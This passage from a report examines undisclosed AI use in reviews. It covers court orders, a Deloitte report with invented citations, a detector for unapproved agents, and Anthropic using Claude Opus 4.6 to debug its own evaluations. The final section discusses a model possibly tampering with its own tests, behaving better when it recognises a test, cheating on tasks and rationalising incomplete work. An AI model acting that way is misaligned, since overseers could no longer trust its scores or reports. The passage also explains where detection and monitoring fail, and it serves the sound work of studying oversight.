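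These logs let researchers see whether a reviewer asked the AI to explain one equation or to write a complete critique. Neither a hidden marker nor a text classifier can distinguish the two. The logs don't include prompts a reviewer sends to another chatbot, and people who agree to have their prompts recorded may be unusually careful about what they ask.

### Applying these methods to a safety case

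A developer could put a hidden marker in the draft of a safety case before sending it to reviewers. This would make most sense for outside reviewers and for staff who might use a personal chatbot account, because the developer has no record of their prompts. The developer could instead search the logs of its own approved model for passages from the draft.

The small number of reviewers would be a serious limitation. ICML could miss most violations and still catch hundreds of people. Suppose that ten people review a safety case, three of them secretly give it to an LLM, and the marker has a sensitivity of 20%. The chance of catching none of the three, which would give the developer a clean result, is 0.8³, or 51%.

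A marker would also interfere with permitted uses. An officer who asked for a summary might find two irrelevant phrases in it, and a model checking the argument for mistakes would receive an instruction unrelated to safety. Staff at AI developers know about hidden instructions, and some would look for them. Style-based detection is weak if the developer lets reviewers polish their writing with an LLM, because AI-sounding prose is then no longer evidence that anyone broke a rule. ICML's organisers foresaw this problem when they allowed polishing under Policy B.

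The order of work in the ICLR trial, which resembles the one for the *PrivacyAlign* annotators, would be easier to adopt. Each critic would submit a list of objections before asking a model what they had missed, so the file would show which objections came first from a person. Critics would also have less reason to secretly use a model for the first list, since they could use one openly afterwards.

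Logging could then work much as it does in the NeurIPS experiment, except that the log would have to stay attached to the critique, or the critic would have to summarise the log in it. NeurIPS removes names because it wants to study reviewers in general, whereas an officer needs to know how AI affected a particular critique.

Kim and colleagues suggest that conferences give reviewers a form for describing their LLM use without stigma. In their example, a reviewer reports using several prompts to help verify whether a theorem was correct. A safety critic could use the same form to state which objections a model had suggested.

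## Court orders and a government report drafted with undeclared AI

In the summer of 2025, outsiders discovered undisclosed AI use in two US court orders and an Australian government report after noticing false quotations, wrong names or books that did not exist. These discoveries were accidental, whereas ICML caught reviewers with markers it had hidden for that purpose. Neither the court orders nor the report was a safety review, but official letters describe in unusual detail how the AI's errors got through.

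### Two withdrawn court orders

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal district court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers wrote to the court about errors in the opinion. Neals withdrew it the next day, and in August issued a new one with the same result. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in a letter asking Neals for an explanation. The errors included two statements by the defendants that were missing from the cited sources, quotations that did not appear in the court decisions they supposedly came from, and wrong outcomes for earlier cases.

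In October, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without disclosing it. Both the judge's office, known as chambers, and the intern's law school prohibited generative AI in research and drafting, but Neals had told staff about the chambers rule only verbally. Drafts normally went through several reviews, in which law clerks checked the citations with a software tool and verified the tool's results. This opinion had none of those reviews because chambers had filed an early draft by mistake.

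Judge Henry Wingate, of the federal district court in southern Mississippi, had a similar problem that July. On the 20th, he temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. In a second letter, Grassley (2025) noted that the order named the wrong parties, misquoted the law and cited declarations from four people who did not appear in the case. The state attorney general's office asked for a correction two days after the order, according to Clarke County Tribune's *Senate Judiciary Chairman wants answers*, and Wingate replaced it the next day.

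Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information about the case. Again, chambers had filed an early draft without the final review. Wingate's letter mentions no rule on staff use of AI, so the clerk may not have broken one, but the parties had to obey an order without knowing that it was drafted with AI.

Neither judge blamed a deadline, although Wingate mentioned "a very busy docket" and courts often issue temporary restraining orders in a hurry. Both letters are the judges' accounts of mistakes in their own chambers. The letters share several nearly identical sentences, and neither judge explains how anyone came to file an unreviewed draft. So it is uncertain whether the usual review would have caught the errors, as both judges imply.

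The judges were also slow to acknowledge the AI use. Neals wrote in a footnote to his new opinion that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", without mentioning ChatGPT. Wingate called the mistakes "clerical" in an August order. Both confirmed the use of AI only after Grassley asked.

Neals has since put the ban in writing. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft, and staff must attach printed copies of the cited cases. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent interim guidance to all federal courts on 31 July, after both incidents. Under this guidance, staff should verify anything an AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use, and to whom, so the decision rests with the people who stand to lose trust by disclosing.

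### Deloitte's assurance review

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, the IT system that automates welfare penalties. Deloitte had to check the system's code against the law and the department's policy, then issue a statement of assurance and a final report. This assignment resembles a safety review more than a court order does, because officials relied on outside experts to judge whether a complex system worked properly.

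The employment department knew about some of the AI use. In a letter that the Australian Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said it had proposed using AI to analyse the code. The employment department had assessed the proposal and agreed to a tool based on ChatGPT, which ran on the employment department's own cloud account.

Shortly before issuing the documents, however, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's internal AI platform, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of *Amato*, a court case about a welfare debt, and to complete and format the citations. An LLM asked to complete a partial citation can invent a plausible title instead of supplying the real one, but both tasks may have seemed too minor to mention.

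The schedule left little time for checking. Emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that on Tuesday 1 July an official proposed that the department send comments by the end of Wednesday, and that Deloitte fix the formatting on Thursday and deliver the report on Friday. The official also listed 11 footnotes with broken links. The non-existent books had no links, so checking links could not have exposed them.

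Deloitte told the Finance Department that its staff had reviewed the AI output and had corrected some errors but missed others. In a later apology, the firm's chief executive conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

The academic Christopher Rudge found the errors, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces an Australian Financial Review story. On 22 August, seven weeks after the delivery date, the newspaper asked about two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. Five days later it asked about a quotation from the judge in *Amato*. The quotation supposedly came from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's order, which had no such paragraphs.

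What Deloitte disclosed about its AI use depended on whom it was addressing:

| Date in 2025 | Document | AI use mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | Letter to the employment department | None |
| 2 September | Letter to the Finance Department | Code analysis, case summary, citations |
| 26 September | Methodology of the revised report, as Deloitte described the changes | Code analysis |
| 14 October | Chief executive's apology | None |

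Readers of the revised report could therefore learn about the AI use that the client had approved, but apparently not about the use that had caused the errors.

Deloitte assured the Finance Department that it had told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations what caused the errors. The employment department denied this. In its September letter, it wrote that nobody had told it AI was the cause (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). The department added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. It demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11.

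Deloitte refunded less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract, as the Australian Greens pointed out in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. By December the government was also reviewing Deloitte's status as an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* describes the government's plan for new contract clauses on contractors' use of AI.

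Deloitte insisted that the errors did not affect its findings, but Rudge suggested that the original claims had not rested on any particular source, according to Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*. Deloitte's list of corrections gives this some support. Six footnotes had cited different pages of the same non-existent book, and Deloitte replaced all six with a single chapter that Crawford wrote with two others. It is hard to believe that the team had relied on that chapter all along. In a safety case, evidence that someone finds only after writing the claim should carry less weight.

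### Police advice to a safety group

A case from January 2026 involves West Midlands Police's advice to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which had to decide whether a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv was safe. The group barred the Israeli club's supporters. The police inspectorate found eight inaccuracies in the advice, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). One was a reference to a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that Microsoft's Copilot had invented. The National (2026) reports that others included an overstated number of Dutch police officers at an earlier match.

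The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told MPs that the non-existent match came from a Google search and that the force had not used AI. He corrected this in a letter weeks later. If he believed his first answer, he did not know how his staff had produced the evidence. Shadow IT research would predict that company officers who approve a model's release also do not know how their staff produced the safety evidence.

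The invented match may not have changed the decision. Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports that the group relied on oral briefings at two meetings in October 2025. For HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), inspectors had unusually good evidence about this because they reviewed video recordings and documents from both meetings and from four internal police meetings. Without similar records, an AI developer that discovered a model had invented part of a safety report might be unable to tell whether the invention had influenced the decision.

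### Why careful use stays hidden

In the three cases from 2025, somebody outside the organisation knew enough to recognise an error. CorMedix's lawyers knew what their client had said, Mississippi's lawyers knew who the parties were, and Crawford knew which books she had written. Other scandals follow the same pattern. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents when organisations named in it denied its claims about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*). A second Deloitte report, for a Canadian provincial government, cited fake studies under the names of real researchers, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025).

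An intern who asked ChatGPT for relevant cases and then read every one of them would probably never appear in such a list, because the opinion would contain no false quotations for lawyers to complain about. The intern would still have broken the same rule. Ordinary review can also hide AI use. If Neals's clerks had checked the draft, they might have corrected the quotations and blamed them on a careless intern. The known cases therefore came to light only because someone used AI without disclosing it and nobody removed its errors.

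This selection effect can even make the heavier user of AI look better. Suppose staff in one office secretly use AI for 10 documents and check none of them, and half contain a false citation. Staff in another office secretly use it for 200 documents but check them carefully, and only 1% contain one. If outsiders notice every false citation, the first office has five known cases and the second has two, although the second used AI 20 times as often. The number of known cases therefore doesn't show how common undisclosed use is.

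Visible errors are also a poor guide to whether undisclosed use is increasing. MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Newer models that look up their sources probably invent fewer of them, so visible errors could become rarer even as undisclosed use grows. Such errors still occur, though. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reported in September on a ruling about grant notices from the US health department.

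The judges' new procedures have the same limitation. If staff attach a printed copy of every cited case, a reviewer will notice when a case doesn't exist, but not when an LLM wrote an argument based on real cases.

### What outsiders could check in a safety review

Even the Deloitte report contained evidence that Rudge could not have checked. Several footnotes cited interview records and other documents "held on file". The employment department reviewed the references after the scandal broke and marked these as accurate, noting in some cases that they were not publicly available. Most of the evidence in a safety review may also be impossible for outsiders to check, since a system card usually leaves out most of the model's answers and the grader's reasons.

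The department's check also shows how easily people can miss signs of AI use when they are looking for something else. One web address in the report ended with the department's site name three times, each followed by "+2", which looks like leftover formatting from a chatbot's list of sources. The checker had set out to establish whether the page existed and, since it did, marked the reference as accurate.

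Errors in a safety review may also be harder to recognise. If an LLM grades a dangerous answer as harmless, the resulting score is slightly lower but doesn't look wrong. If it overlooks an alarming transcript or a serious objection, the report doesn't mention it, and readers can't search for an objection nobody raised the way they can look up a suspicious book title in a library catalogue.

Mistakes in court orders are also easier to catch because the losing side has the case file and a reason to look for them. Mississippi's lawyers took only two days to find mistakes in their case. When a developer decides to release a model, no opposing party has access to the evidence. Outside evaluators such as METR come closest, but they see only what the developer agrees to show them. For these reasons, the absence of a similar scandal at an AI developer is very weak evidence that its staff disclose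 their AI use.

An outsider who found an error might never learn its cause. Grassley could demand answers from the judges as part of the Senate's oversight of the courts, and Deloitte's letters were released through freedom-of-information requests. Such requests generally don't cover a private developer's internal emails, so a journalist who spotted a false claim in a system card would depend on the developer's explanation. Deloitte's first explanation was that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources".

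The developer is in a much better position to check. It could pick a random sample of claims from each safety report, trace them to the original transcripts and scores, and ask the staff responsible how they produced each one. It would find errors by tracing the claims, much as Rudge did. Asking staff about their methods could reveal AI use careful enough to leave no errors, if they answer honestly.

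## A test of software that detects unapproved AI agents

An employer can look for AI software on staff laptops instead of waiting for a false quotation to reveal that someone used AI. Inventories of installed programs find ordinary shadow IT, but they can miss an agent that is just a short script nobody installed. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for such agents on Windows laptops, and a small test of how well it works.

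### The traces an agent leaves

Canale and Soulis distinguish six kinds of trace. They compared Claude Code, which was running on the test laptop, with an agent they wrote for the test as a short Python script.

| Kind of trace | Claude Code | Home-made agent |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Its own program in a recognisable folder | Only Python, which many scripts use |
| Activity | Starts command shells | Starts a command shell |
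| Connection | To Anthropic's servers | To Anthropic's servers |
| Installation | Editor extension, software package, launcher | None |
| Settings | Configuration and data folders | None |
| History | Recent changes in its history folder | None |

A command shell is a program that runs typed commands from a user or another program. Agents often need one to do anything beyond producing text. A scan can find Claude Code even when nobody is using it, but it can find the home-made agent only while the script runs, and only through the connection and the shell.

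### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

Security software often recognises unknown malware by its behaviour, and agents have typical behaviour too. They hold a connection to a remote service and run commands between messages. But software package installers also download files over an encrypted connection and run commands. Canale and Soulis call a program a "behavioural twin" if it behaves exactly like an agent but connects to a service unrelated to AI.

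In their argument, *β*(*p*) stands for everything about how a program *p* behaves except the names of the program and the services it contacts. If an agent *a* and a harmless program *b* are twins, then *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*). Any detector that uses only *β* must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the harmless program.

Canale and Soulis call this trivial, and it doesn't rule out every behavioural method. LLMs send their answers in a stream of small pieces, and a more sophisticated detector might recognise that rhythm. There may also be few harmless programs that behave exactly like a real agent.

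Agent Detector instead starts by checking whether a program is connected to an AI service in its 184-entry catalogue. It then checks whether the same program has started a shell. It also looks for the other traces in the table, but never reads prompts or file contents.

### The test and its results

Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents. Most contacted a real AI service with an invalid key, so the service rejected every request and no model answered. Nearly all kept their connection and shell open throughout, which made them easier to find than many real agents.

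The test also included nine harmless workloads and three AI components that aren't agents on their own, such as a script that queries a model but can't run commands. Of the harmless workloads, three were counterparts of agents in the test, five were ordinary programming tasks, and one was a script that had inherited an AI-related setting but didn't use AI. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one workstation and observed each program for 24 seconds.

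The test compared Agent Detector with a list of known program names and two behavioural rules. The broad rule flagged any program that had both an encrypted connection and a shell. The narrow rule flagged such programs only if they were the kind that run scripts. The table shows how many programs each method flagged in most of the five runs.

| Method | Agents (of 12) | AI components (of 3) | Harmless workloads (of 9) |
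|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. Elsewhere on the workstation, the broad rule also flagged a code editor and Windows File Explorer, so an employer that used it would send warnings to most of its programmers.

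Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. It found two of the agents in only three of five runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program twice after it failed on this same test, once because it flagged a harmless script and once because it missed four agents, so those five cases are no longer a fair test. When they repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents.

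Nine harmless workloads are also too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A detector that raised no false alarms on nine workloads could still, at 95% confidence, have a false-alarm rate of up to 34%. Repeating the same nine workloads five times doesn't help much, because it doesn't test any other programs. The comparison is good evidence that simple behavioural rules confuse agents with their twins, but it can't be used to predict how often Agent Detector would be wrong across a company.

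### Repeated scans

Real agents are often active only in bursts. One synthetic agent imitated this by contacting its AI service every ten seconds and closing the connection five seconds later. Canale and Soulis scanned it at random intervals, and Agent Detector reported it in 15 of the 40 scans.

Repeated scans should improve the odds of finding an agent. If each scan independently has a one-in-three chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of six scans does is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91%.

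But scans may not be independent. In the main test, both the scans and the agent's calls followed regular schedules, so the scans in each run fell at nearly the same moments in the agent's cycle. Agent Detector found this agent in three of the five runs with ordinary user rights and in none of the five with administrator rights. The results depended on whether the last scan began before or after the agent closed a connection, about 26 seconds into the run, and not on the rights. In the extreme case, where every scan falls at the same point in the cycle, the chance of detection with six scans is still one in three, the same as with one.

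Working habits could have a similar effect. In normal use, Agent Detector scans shortly after an employee logs on and then every hour. If the employee uses an agent only while finishing a monthly report, most scans will run when no agent is active. The 91% figure therefore applies at best to six scans that all take place while the agent is running.

The one-in-three figure also comes from a single provider, Anthropic, which publishes network addresses that it uses only for its own service. Other providers share addresses with unrelated websites. Agent Detector can recognise a connection to one of these providers only for a few minutes after the laptop looks up the provider's name, so an hourly scan will usually miss a long-running connection. The software also can't find agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud.

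### How unapproved tools could multiply

Canale and Soulis argue that agents will make shadow IT grow faster because they are tools that can build other tools. An employee might ask an agent for a script that sorts incoming files, and that script might call a model and create more scripts.

Their model tracks the number of unapproved tools from month to month. Each month, the organisation retires or staff abandon a share *δ* of the tools. A share *φ* of the tools can create others, and each of these creates *σ* tools per month. Leaving aside the tools that employees and their agents add directly, the stock each month is (1 − *δ* + *σφ*) times the previous month's. If *σφ* is larger than *δ*, the stock grows exponentially.

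Suppose 5% of tools disappear each month, a fifth of the rest can create others, and each of these creates one every two months. Then *σφ* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the stock grows by 5% a month even if employees add nothing, doubling in about 14 months. If the organisation instead removes 15% a month, and employees with agents each add half a tool a month, the stock settles at 0.5/(0.15 − 0.10) = 10 tools per employee. Because an organisation can't deliberately remove a tool it hasn't found, Canale and Soulis consider detection necessary for control, but not sufficient.

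This argument is theoretical. Canale and Soulis chose their numbers to illustrate the model, and they know of no measurement of *σ*, the quantity that matters most. A real organisation would also run out of useful tasks, computing budget or attention long before the curve went very far.

Some evidence suggests that the process had not started everywhere by early 2026. The infrastructure leaders interviewed for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* reported plenty of unapproved chatbot use but no unapproved agents. But they could report only what they had noticed, and programmers at an AI developer are much more likely to build agents than staff at a water company.

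Even without exponential growth, tools that build tools could lead to undisclosed AI use in a safety review. A tester might ask an agent for a script that scores answers, and the script might send the difficult ones to a model. If colleagues reuse the script without reading it, they will report scores that depend on a model's judgement without having decided to use one.

### Informing users instead of blocking agents

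When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window but doesn't stop the agent. The window lists the AI tools on the laptop, marks each as approved or not, and links to the company's policy. The user has to tick a box to close the window, which returns at every scan until the agent is gone. Users who have only approved tools never see it.

Canale and Soulis give three reasons for this choice. Most employees who use unapproved agents do so in good faith and may not know the policy. A company that blocks tools before it understands who uses them may lead employees to hide their use. Employers that want to block a program already have other software for that. Some of the infrastructure leaders also worried about blocking. One warned that a ban could move AI use to personal devices, where "we can't see it at all". However, the one organisation in that study with no known shadow AI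 credited early blocking.

No employees took part in the test, so it provides no evidence on whether the notice changes what people do. The notice should help people who break a rule without knowing about it. It will probably do less for those who know the rule and have already justified breaking it to themselves, and anyone may stop reading a window that appears every hour.

### When everyone connects to the same model

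A connection to an AI service can help reveal an unapproved agent at a bank or a water company, where many programs have no reason to make such a connection. At an AI developer, these connections are part of ordinary work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic reports elsewhere that Claude Code users in general average 20 hours a week in the tool.

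A connection to an AI service is weaker evidence of forbidden use when more reviewers connect for permitted purposes. Suppose one reviewer in ten uses AI for a forbidden purpose on a given day, and all of them connect to an AI service. If 5% of the other reviewers also connect that day, a connection raises the probability that a reviewer used AI for a forbidden purpose from 10% to 69%. If 98% of the others connect, it raises the probability only to 10.2%.

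The argument about twins applies more strongly here. Agent Detector can distinguish an agent from its twin because they contact different services. But a tester who uses the company's model to fix a chart and one who uses it to write a critique that a person is supposed to write may both run the same program, with the same behaviour, connected to the same service. A detector that relies only on these facts cannot tell the two uses apart. They differ in the task, and Agent Detector is designed not to collect information about tasks.

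Canale and Soulis encountered a small version of this problem in their own test. They used an AI coding agent to run it, and Agent Detector attributed one of the test programs to that agent. The attribution was correct, because the coding agent had started the program, but it was useless for the experiment. They had to change how the test programs started so that the detector would no longer link them to the coding agent. A company where agents start much of the software may have no such simple way to separate the use that matters from the rest.

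Agent Detector could still help a developer find a rival's coding agent on a work laptop. But it ignores connections from web browsers, which Canale and Soulis leave to other controls, so it would miss a reviewer pasting a safety report into a chatbot's website. It would also miss any undisclosed use of an approved tool.

### Usage records tied to a document

To find such use, a developer would need records of what staff used a model for. A useful record would list the person, the model and its version, the time, and the safety report or test results involved. The developer could then search for sessions that contained passages from a report and compare those sessions with what the report's authors disclosed.

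| | Authors disclosed AI use | Authors disclosed none |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching session found** | The developer can check whether the disclosure is complete | Possible undisclosed use |
| **No matching session** | Staff used another tool, or the records have gaps | No use, or use that the records don't cover |

A full record, unlike a hidden marker, could show what the reviewer asked the model to do and whether the reviewer had written any objections before asking the model for more.

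Even so, a match would be a reason to ask questions, not proof of wrongdoing. An agent searching a shared folder may open a draft safety case while looking for something else. Participants in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* also described suppliers who switched on AI features in approved software with little notice, so a program might summarise a document without the reader asking.

A developer can study such records without reading them one by one. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025, sorting them by coding task and, for August, by team. The analysis found, for instance, that the alignment and safety team used Claude Code to build visual interfaces more than most teams did, often to display data.

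That analysis couldn't show whether any of the charts ended up in a safety report, because the categories described the type of work and not where it was used. A developer could add categories such as "grading test answers" and "criticising a safety case" to estimate how common each use is without identifying anyone, but an officer judging a particular critique would need the individual record.

Linking AI output to finished work is difficult even for code, where software keeps a detailed history of changes. Anthropic says its system for attributing merged code to Claude has gaps. Prose is probably harder to trace, since a reviewer may read a model's objection and write it up in different words.

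Anthropic plans to collect much more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of having central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and of using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. The company wants to prevent theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. It doesn't mention undisclosed AI use in safety reviews, but the records might reveal it if they cover the people who write and criticise the reports.

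By October 2026 Anthropic had also begun digitally signing all its internal token traffic, as part of a project to verify that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These signatures could help confirm which model produced a recorded answer, but they couldn't show that someone had copied the answer into a report.

### The cost in privacy and trust

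Agent Detector never reads what employees ask, which avoids some privacy problems but also prevents it from recognising a critique that a model wrote. Recognising one would require records of at least part of the conversation. Canale and Soulis point out that even Agent Detector's hourly results add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent.

Under the EU's data protection regulation, employers need a legal basis for this kind of monitoring and may collect only the data its purpose requires. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council first. Canale and Soulis stress that ticking the box in their notice doesn't count as consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse their employer.

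Staff may object even when the employer isn't trying to catch anyone. Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune in April that Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, which it wanted for training AI. Some employees began calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", according to The American Bazaar (2026), and by early June the company was easing the programme. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* reports that Meta had responded that it had monitored activity on work computers in some form for years. Employees who tolerate ordinary security logs may not accept more detailed records, or a new use for them.

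A company can also use records to find leakers, which staff fear more. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's security team uses a version of ChatGPT for this. The team gives it a news article, and it searches internal documents, Slack messages and emails for the source and suggests who had access. It is unclear whether this has ever identified anyone.

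This matters for safety reviews because good reviewers have to ask awkward questions, such as whether the company's main argument for releasing a model is wrong. If they think a manager might read those questions later, they may stop asking the company's model. Some might use a chatbot on their own phone instead, and the developer would not get the record it wanted.

A developer could reduce these drawbacks by keeping detailed records only for sessions that involve safety review documents and letting only a small group outside the reviewers' line of management see the records. It could also store a fingerprint of each passage, a short code that can show an exact match without revealing the rest of the conversation. A match would show that part of a draft safety case went to a model, but someone would still have to ask the reviewer what the model contributed.

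## Anthropic's use of Claude Opus 4.6 in testing Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model to help test itself. Of the published cases, this one is the closest to undisclosed AI use in a safety review, because it happened during a developer's own tests. It shows why testers use AI, and how little readers may know about the effect on the results even after a disclosure. It is not evidence that anyone hid their use of AI, since Anthropic disclosed it.

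### What Anthropic disclosed

The disclosure is one paragraph in a document of about 200 pages, under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic wrote that it had used the model "extensively" through Claude Code to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems. This infrastructure is the software that gives a model its tasks, runs its answers and records its scores, so a bug in it can change a score. For example, if the software cuts a model off after ten minutes instead of an hour, the model will look less capable than it is.

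Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence "the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". Such a model might make its scores on dangerous tasks look reassuringly low. The company gave two reasons for thinking that this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6:

- It believed that models trained under its current practices were unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals".
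- It had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

Anthropic was more worried about later models. It warned that as models become more capable and schedules stay short, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, or rely on a model for tasks that affect the integrity of the tests. Anthropic said it was monitoring this risk and developing mitigations, but did not describe the mitigations in that paragraph.

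Heavy workloads are also a common cause of shadow IT, and the schedule for Opus 4.6 was tight. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out that Anthropic was releasing models a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days. Nothing suggests that the staff who used Opus 4.6 broke a rule, so their use resembles business-managed IT more than shadow IT. But testers who turn to a model because of a tight deadline also have less time to record what it did.

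### A disclosure without a record

Anthropic's paragraph does not identify any test, result or code change that Opus 4.6 affected. It also does not state how many changes the model made, whether a person checked each one, or which of the model's several snapshots was used. Readers who want to treat the affected scores with caution would have to do so for every score, because they can't tell which ones were affected.

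A record of each use would identify the test, the code change, the model version, the employee who approved the change, and the scores before and after it. Anthropic may have much of this internally, because software teams normally keep a history of their code. A published version could be as short as the AI statement in *Silent Revision*.

Anthropic published this kind of detail about other errors in the same system card. In the changelog of a later edition, it explained that better software for detecting cheating had found three more instances on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Anthropic lowered the model's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. In March it made similar corrections for BrowseComp, a test of web research. The new software flagged 11 answers in one version of that test. Anthropic removed the leaked solutions and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight.

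Anthropic did not link any of these corrections to code that Opus 4.6 had changed. The corrections were also tiny and concerned general ability rather than safety. Unlike the paragraph on Opus 4.6, however, they show what went wrong, how the company found it and how far the score moved.

The missing details matter more for some tests than for others. Opus 4.6 had already saturated Anthropic's cyber tests and roughly reached the benchmark thresholds for automated research, so a bug that made it look weaker could hardly have changed the conclusions there. In a biology trial with experts, however, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor, and participants made slightly more critical errors. Anthropic relied partly on this result to conclude that the model had not crossed the next threshold for biological weapons. If staff used Opus 4.6 to analyse that trial, a mistake could have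 affected that conclusion, but readers can't tell from the paragraph whether they did.

### Whether the argument is circular

The disclosure drew criticism within days. Mowshowitz quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called using the model on its own tests "Wild!" and argued that transparency could not replace oversight. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, but thought Anthropic was "marking their own homework". Mowshowitz himself described most of the system card as Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. His worry is fair for the automated tests, but the card also covers an expert trial, a staff survey and tests by several outside organisations.

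The most serious charge is that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. If Opus 4.6 had harmful goals, it might have altered the tests meant to reveal them, and Anthropic would then have found no evidence. The lack of evidence therefore can't prove that the tests were sound.

This objection does not affect the first reason, because Anthropic could have believed that its training was unlikely to produce harmful goals before it tested Opus 4.6. That belief did rest to some extent on AI, since the company had an LLM scan its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power. But tampering with the tests of Opus 4.6 would not make the training any more likely to have gone wrong.

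The second reason depends partly on which tests were affected. Anthropic had looked for harmful goals in simulated scenarios, the model's internal workings and its behaviour during pilot use, and had also enlisted outside testers. Faulty evaluation code could easily distort the simulated scenarios but is less likely to have distorted tests that outsiders ran with their own software.

A small calculation shows the stakes. Suppose we estimate from the argument from training that the chance of harmful goals is 2%, and that sound tests would reveal such goals 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If *p* is the chance before testing and *s* is the tests' sensitivity, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ps*).

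| What a model with harmful goals could do to the tests | Sensitivity | Chance of harmful goals after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.4% |
| Make them half as sensitive | 40% | 1.2% |
| Disable them | 0% | 2% |

In the worst case, the clean result is worthless and the chance stays at 2%. So if Anthropic's first reason is strong enough by itself, the charge of circularity can defeat the second reason but not the conclusion. Someone who trusts the training less and starts at 20% has more cause for concern, because sound tests would reduce the chance to about 5%, while disabled tests would leave it at 20%.

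A month later, the independent evaluator METR assessed both reasons in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), where they appear almost word for word as the first two of Anthropic's four general claims about the model. METR agreed with both but was uncertain about the third, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR's main worry was that the model could recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. If the third claim is wrong, the sensitivity in the calculation is low even if nobody touched the code.

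In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic therefore can't simply reuse the reasons it gave in February for a later model that helps to test itself.

### Mistakes without a hidden goal

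Both of Anthropic's reasons concern a model that works against its developer. A model with no long-term aim can also damage a test, by mistake or by taking a shortcut to finish a task. This seems the more likely problem, and Anthropic's warning about poorly understood code fits it better.

METR noticed that Opus 4.6 often rationalised incomplete solutions, for instance by calling a problem "unlikely to affect core functionality". A tester with a deadline might accept that explanation for an error left in the scoring code. In METR's measurements, the model cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though METR cautioned that this comparison was not rigorous. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more than 10% of the time. A model that sometimes cheats on programming tasks needs close supervision when it repairs the software that scores it.

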